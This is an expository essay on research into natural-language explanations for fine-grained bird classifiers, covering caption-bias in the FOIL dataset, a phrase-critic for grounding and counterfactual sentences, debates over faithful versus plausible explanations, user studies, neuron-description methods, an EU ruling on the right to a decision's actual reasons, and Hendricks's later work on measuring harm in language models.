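Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, reached 89.33% on the first task with a simple model that received only the words of the caption. People had judged 92.89% of captions correctly, and the critic had seemed to come close to that. In 96.56% of the test captions, the word that most influenced the simple model was the replaced one. Shekhar and colleagues had tried to remove such clues from the wording, and their own model without images had scored only 55.62%. According to Madhyastha and colleagues, Shekhar's group later acknowledged the bias and began working on a fix.

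The critic also receives the words and was trained on captions with the same bias. Its accuracy may have risen from 56.68% to 87.00% because it learned to interpret grounding scores, as Hendricks and colleagues concluded, or because it learned which words tend to be replacements. The result for finding the wrong word has the same weakness. The result for correcting the word is perhaps better evidence, since Madhyastha and colleagues did not show that text alone was enough for that task. The test with birds is more convincing than any of these results because people compared the phrases with the photographs.

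*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) still uses FOIL to test how often a caption metric prefers the original caption to the altered one. Errors less artificial than FOIL's proved hard to locate, even for much larger models. In *HalDec-Bench* (2025), the best of four models marked passages that overlapped with the real errors by only 19.6% on average, measured as the shared text divided by all the text in either passage.

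### Why not another bird?

The critic can also help explain why a bird does not belong to some other species. In these papers, a counterfactual explanation is a sentence saying which missing feature would have pointed to another class. The workshop paper *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." People had not written such sentences for the bird photographs, and collecting them would have been laborious, since each photograph would need a separate reason for each of the 199 species it did not show.

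For a photograph of a cardinal, the method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar photograph of a different species by comparing the network's features. Suppose it shows a scarlet tanager, which is also red.
2. Use the 2016 generator to write explanations for photographs of scarlet tanagers, and extract phrases such as "red bird" and "black wings".
3. Score each phrase against the cardinal photograph with the phrase-critic. "Red bird" fits, so it should score well. Choose the phrase with the lowest score, here "black wings".
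4. Turn the phrase into a negative statement with a simple grammatical rule, and add it to "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because".

A feature the bird lacks can be more useful in an explanation than the features it has. For a blue-winged warbler, the 2016 system generated a description of a yellow bird with a black wing and a pointy black beak, which would also fit a common yellowthroat. The counterfactual explanation was that the bird was not a common yellowthroat because it did not have a black face. People rarely mention that a yellow bird has a yellow face, so the output of a generator trained on their descriptions is unlikely to include that detail.

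Hendricks and colleagues measured phrase error, the share of cases in which the supposedly missing feature appeared in a human description of the photograph. It was 7.37% with the phrase-critic and 16.26% when they chose a phrase at random. A simpler checker, which judged whether a phrase applied to the whole photograph without locating the feature, had an error of 8.99%. The critic more than halves the error of random choice, but that error is already fairly low, partly because people mention only some of what they see. If a bird has black wings that nobody described, phrase error does not count the mistake of calling them missing. The critic may also give a low score to a feature that is merely hidden from view.

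In a second test, they added the counterfactual phrase to an ordinary explanation as if the bird had that feature. A good phrase should mislead the text classifier from the 2016 system. The phrase chosen by the critic lowered the classifier's accuracy from 54.38% to 36.62%, while a random phrase from the other species lowered it to 39.54%. Most of the drop therefore came from mentioning any feature of the wrong species, and using the critic to choose the phrase added about three points.

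Neither test involves the image classifier. The method never alters the photograph to see whether the classifier changes its answer, so it cannot show that black wings would have turned "cardinal" into "scarlet tanager". Hendricks and colleagues had considered altering the input, but they noted that existing methods made changes too small for people to notice and that changing just the color of a wing in a real photograph was difficult. They compared phrases instead and, as before, offered the sentences as justifications.

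In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) found a way to run such a test without editing the photograph. They used the same bird dataset and a classifier that divides its internal features into a 7-by-7 grid. They replaced cells from one bird's photograph with cells from another's, choosing at each step the swap that most favored the second species, until the classifier changed its answer. This took an average of 5.3 swaps for similar species and 7.4 for species chosen at random. Both groups compared a crested auklet with a red-faced cormorant. Hendricks and colleagues' sentence mentioned the lack of a long flat bill, and Goyal and colleagues' method also picked out the beak. Some swaps were harder to interpret, such as one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

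Work on image classifiers now often uses "counterfactual explanation" in this stricter sense. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) aims to show how minimal changes to the input lead to a different decision. Editing one feature of a real photograph has also become practical. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses image editors that follow written instructions to change a single visual concept, then compares the two pictures to check that little else has changed. One could use such an editor to give the cardinal black wings, then run the classifier again.

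## Whether the sentences explain the classifier

Hendricks and her co-authors did not claim that their sentences reported how the classifier chose its label. In their workshop paper on counterfactual sentences, they wrote that their text "is not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". They were less careful in the abstract, where they recommended natural-language explanations as a way for an AI agent "to articulate a reasoning process".

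Hendricks says any fine-grained classifier could replace the one in her thesis. The sentence generator would probably need retraining, though, because it uses the classifier's features.

Two bird classifiers could compute the same features but weigh them differently in the last step. One might recognize a western grebe mainly by its red eye, the other mainly by the water around it. If both label a photograph "western grebe", the generator receives the same input in either case, so the probability of any given sentence is the same. A sentence about a red eye would be right about the first classifier and wrong about the second, and a reader could not tell which one had made the decision.

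### Comparing the sentences with a heat map

Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019), in *FLEX*, raised two objections to the 2016 system. The first is that its sentences can describe features that aren't visible in the photograph. The system gave two Le Conte's sparrows the same sentence about black streaks on the crown, although the streaks were visible on only one of them. The phrase-critic can catch this kind of error.

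The second objection is that the classifier may use different features from the ones people mention, and the phrase-critic can't help with that. People distinguish a cardinal by the black patch on its face. For one photograph, the classifier's confidence that the bird was a cardinal fell from 96% to 77% when Wickramanayake and her co-authors covered the black patch, and to 67% when they covered the crown. The classifier seems to have relied more on the crown, so a sentence that mentioned only the black face would have been misleading about the decision, even though it was true of the bird. This is only one bird, though, and the size of the covered area may matter too.

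Their own system, FLEX, gives the sentence generator information about the decision. Each filter in the classifier produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. FLEX gives a map the weight

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

where $y_c$ is the score for the predicted class, $a_{ij}$ is the activation at one position and $Z$ is the number of positions. A large positive weight means that stronger activation in this map would raise the score. FLEX then links each important map to the word that most consistently accompanies it in the human descriptions, such as "crown". During training, the generator earns a reward for using the words linked to the decision. It also earns one for words that people used about the same photograph or species, so human habits of description still have a strong influence.

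To measure faithfulness, Wickramanayake and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the regions that most influenced the classifier's score. They took the body part nearest the hottest point and looked up the words for it in the human description of the photograph. Their decision-relevance score is the share of those words that also appear in the generated sentence:

$$\text{DREL} = \frac{|O_T \cap G_J|}{|O_T|}$$

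Here $O_T$ is the set of words for the important part and $G_J$ is the set of words in the generated sentence. If the heat map peaks at the throat of a Bohemian waxwing, a sentence gets credit for mentioning the throat. FLEX mentioned the throat for one such bird, while the 2016 model described its wing and crown. The table gives scores out of 100 for the birds and for a second dataset of people doing various activities.

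| System | Birds | Human activities |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 17.85 | 16.11 |
| FLEX without the reward for relevant words | 16.48 | 14.13 |
| 2016 model | 15.67 | 13.46 |
| Baseline that only describes the image | 13.67 | 13.48 |

FLEX has the highest score on both datasets. For birds, the 2016 model scores almost halfway from the baseline to FLEX, even though it has no information about which features mattered. This is probably because people and classifiers often use the same parts of a bird. For human activities, the 2016 model does no better than the baseline.

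The test somewhat favors FLEX, because FLEX selects its words with gradients and Grad-CAM also uses gradients to draw its heat maps. Similarly, the 2016 text classifier both rewarded the sentences and judged them. Wickramanayake and colleagues also chose the strength of the reward by its effect on the decision-relevance score, but every setting they tried beat the 2016 model on birds. A more basic limit is that heat maps are coarse. The researchers point out that a hot spot on a bird's head does not show whether the shape of the beak or the color of the eye mattered.

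Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stated the objection more generally. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a text generator trained on human explanations will mostly learn to be plausible, with no guarantee that it will be faithful. Hendricks's systems fit this case closely, although they learned from descriptions of birds instead of explanations. FLEX fits it in part, because its generator also imitates human sentences. The decision-relevance score depends on human answers, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using to measure faithfulness because such answers reflect what people think the model should do.

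A misleading reason for a bird's label does little harm. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness practically unattainable because any explanation simplifies the model, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and work out how much is enough for a given use.

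### Deciding whether to accept a label

An unfaithful justification could still help someone decide whether a label is right. Hendricks tested this in her thesis. Participants studied example photographs with the classifier's predictions, the correct labels and the explanations. They then decided whether to accept its predictions for new photographs. Half of these predictions were wrong. With the photograph alone, people did about as well as chance. When they also had a sentence and boxes around the features it mentioned, they decided correctly about 62% of the time, a significant improvement (p < 0.01). Hendricks had modeled the experiment on an earlier one in which heat maps did not help people with a similar task. She suggests that text worked better because it is explicit and easy for non-experts to understand.

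Hendricks hid the predicted label from the participants because an experienced bird watcher could have rejected a wrong label without using the explanation. But people who had only the photograph then had to accept or reject a prediction without knowing what it was, so they could hardly have done better than chance. The others' only clue to the label was the explanation, which the generator had written for the predicted species. If the photograph showed a brown bird and the sentence described a red one, they had good reason to reject the prediction. The study therefore shows that the sentences contain usable information about the label, but not that they help more than the label itself or a typical photograph of the predicted species would.

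Inaccurate sentences may even have been useful, because they could reveal a wrong label. When the researchers labeled a cliff swallow "painted bunting" in 2016, the generator described a red belly and a blue head, which the bird did not have. The phrase-critic selects the sentence that best fits the photograph, so if the label is wrong, it may discard the sentences that would have exposed the mistake and keep a generic one about a small bird with a pointed beak. Better grounding could then make wrong labels harder to detect. Hendricks did not test this, which would have required comparing explanations with and without the critic. The effect might be small, since the critic can only choose among sentences written for the wrong species, and all of them may contain an obvious mismatch.

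The practical benefit also depends on which mistakes people avoid. They could reach 62% accuracy by accepting 62% of the correct predictions and rejecting 62% of the wrong ones, or by accepting every correct prediction and rejecting only 24% of the wrong ones. In ordinary use, the classifier is right about 84% of the time. People who followed the first pattern would still decide correctly 62% of the time, so they would do better to accept every prediction. With the second pattern, they would decide correctly 88% of the time.

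Jacovi and Goldberg explain why even a clear benefit to users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. To help users, explanations only need to look more convincing when the prediction is correct. Hendricks's sentences may have helped in the same way, because a sentence for the right species is more likely to match the photograph.

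Later studies of bird classification give mixed support for the idea that explanations help people catch errors. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports a benefit from explanations that match parts of one photograph to parts of others, but lookalike species remained difficult. When a California gull was labeled "western gull", 21 users given one type of explanation and 15 given another failed to reject the label. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024) describes a case in which users redirected the classifier's attention and its answer changed from rufous hummingbird to Anna's hummingbird, which made them more likely to reject the original, correct label.

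These studies used images as explanations, so they don't directly test Hendricks's view that text is easier for non-experts. In the interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people tended to prefer explanations with boxes around parts of the bird to lists of its features. One participant liked that the boxes avoided "the whole language issue". Two said such explanations could help them spot the AI's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) includes a test closer to Hendricks's sentences, in which people categorize 20 birds using only generated text. They have no photograph to compare with the text, so the task measures only how well the words identify the species.

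### Putting the network's features into words

Other researchers tried to describe the inside of the network itself. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) cites both of Hendricks's main papers as work on explaining individual decisions, then turns to individual neurons. Its method, MILAN, finds the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly and marks the regions responsible. A captioning network that learned from human descriptions of such regions proposes candidates, and MILAN chooses the description $d$ with the highest value of

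$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The first term favors descriptions that fit the regions. The second penalizes descriptions that are common for neurons in general, much as the discriminative loss discouraged sentences that would fit any bird.

Researchers can test a description of a neuron by deleting the neuron. In one experiment, the MILAN team trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct label printed in a corner. When they tested it on photographs with random labels printed there, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photographs without the misleading text. MILAN identified 300 of the 1,024 units it examined as related to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while a similar procedure that didn't use the descriptions raised it by less than one point.

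Hendricks's sentences were never tested this way. The researchers used the words "text" and "letters" to find neurons to remove, and the classifier then relied less on printed labels. Still, removing them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and describing a neuron does not explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label. MILAN also depends on a captioning network that learned from people's descriptions, and it makes mistakes such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. *CoSy* (2024) criticizes MILAN's reliance on a specially collected set of descriptions, which limits its use on other tasks.

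Agreement with human descriptions is a weaker test than deletion. *DeViL* (2023) uses the same set of descriptions and compares methods by BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Its own method scores 0.382, compared with 0.381 for ClipCap, an ordinary captioning model, and 0.362 for MILAN. Since the human annotators described what activates each neuron, a high score is some evidence that a description is accurate, but it doesn't show what the neuron contributes to a decision.

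The 2026 work on explanation-driven counterfactual testing applies a comparable test to vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture and give reasons for their answers. If the answer stays the same after the feature cited in the reason is edited out of the picture, the answer did not depend on that feature alone, even if the reason sounded sensible.

### A right to the actual reason

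The difference between a plausible reason and the actual one can also matter in law. The European Union's highest court considered such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment. When she asked how the assessment worked, the company behind it gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

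The Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a believable reason that played no part in the decision would not be enough. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not suffice either. The law therefore requires both the faithfulness of an introspective explanation and the readability of a justification.

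The Court suggested that telling the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation in the strict sense, because it depends on what the system would have done with the other data. Hendricks's sentences about missing features would not qualify. The judges did not cite her work. Their ruling concerns automated decisions that significantly affect people, so it would not apply to bird labels.

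### From explanations to bias and harm

Hendricks needed faithful explanations in another part of her thesis, on gender bias in image captions. She wanted captioning models to choose between "man" and "woman" by the person's appearance rather than by guessing from the rest of the scene. To check this, she used methods that show which parts of an image influenced the choice of word. A justification like those for the birds would not have been enough, because a model that guessed from the surroundings could still produce a true sentence about the person's hair.

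She hoped that progress in explainable AI would let researchers find and reduce bias with more confidence. She also warned that popular methods had serious shortcomings. Some produced similar heat maps for a trained network and for one with random weights.

At DeepMind, Hendricks turned to the harms of language models. Her talk *Towards Rigorous Benchmarking and Mitigation of Harm in Language Models* (Hendricks, 2023) discussed how to anticipate, measure and reduce them. One problem was that researchers measured toxic output with classifiers designed to moderate online comments between people. Language models produce many other kinds of text, on which these classifiers can fail. As in 2016, the results depended on whether an automatic evaluation method suited the task.

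Her main example was Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind trained to follow specific rules, such as not pretending to have a body. Sparrow followed the rules better than earlier versions, but it was more likely to rely on stereotypes when a question was ambiguous. It could also cite evidence for its answers, though that evidence sometimes came from internet forums. Hendricks called rigorous measurement the hardest part of the work, because models soon do well on fixed tests and measuring harm requires new methods centered on users.
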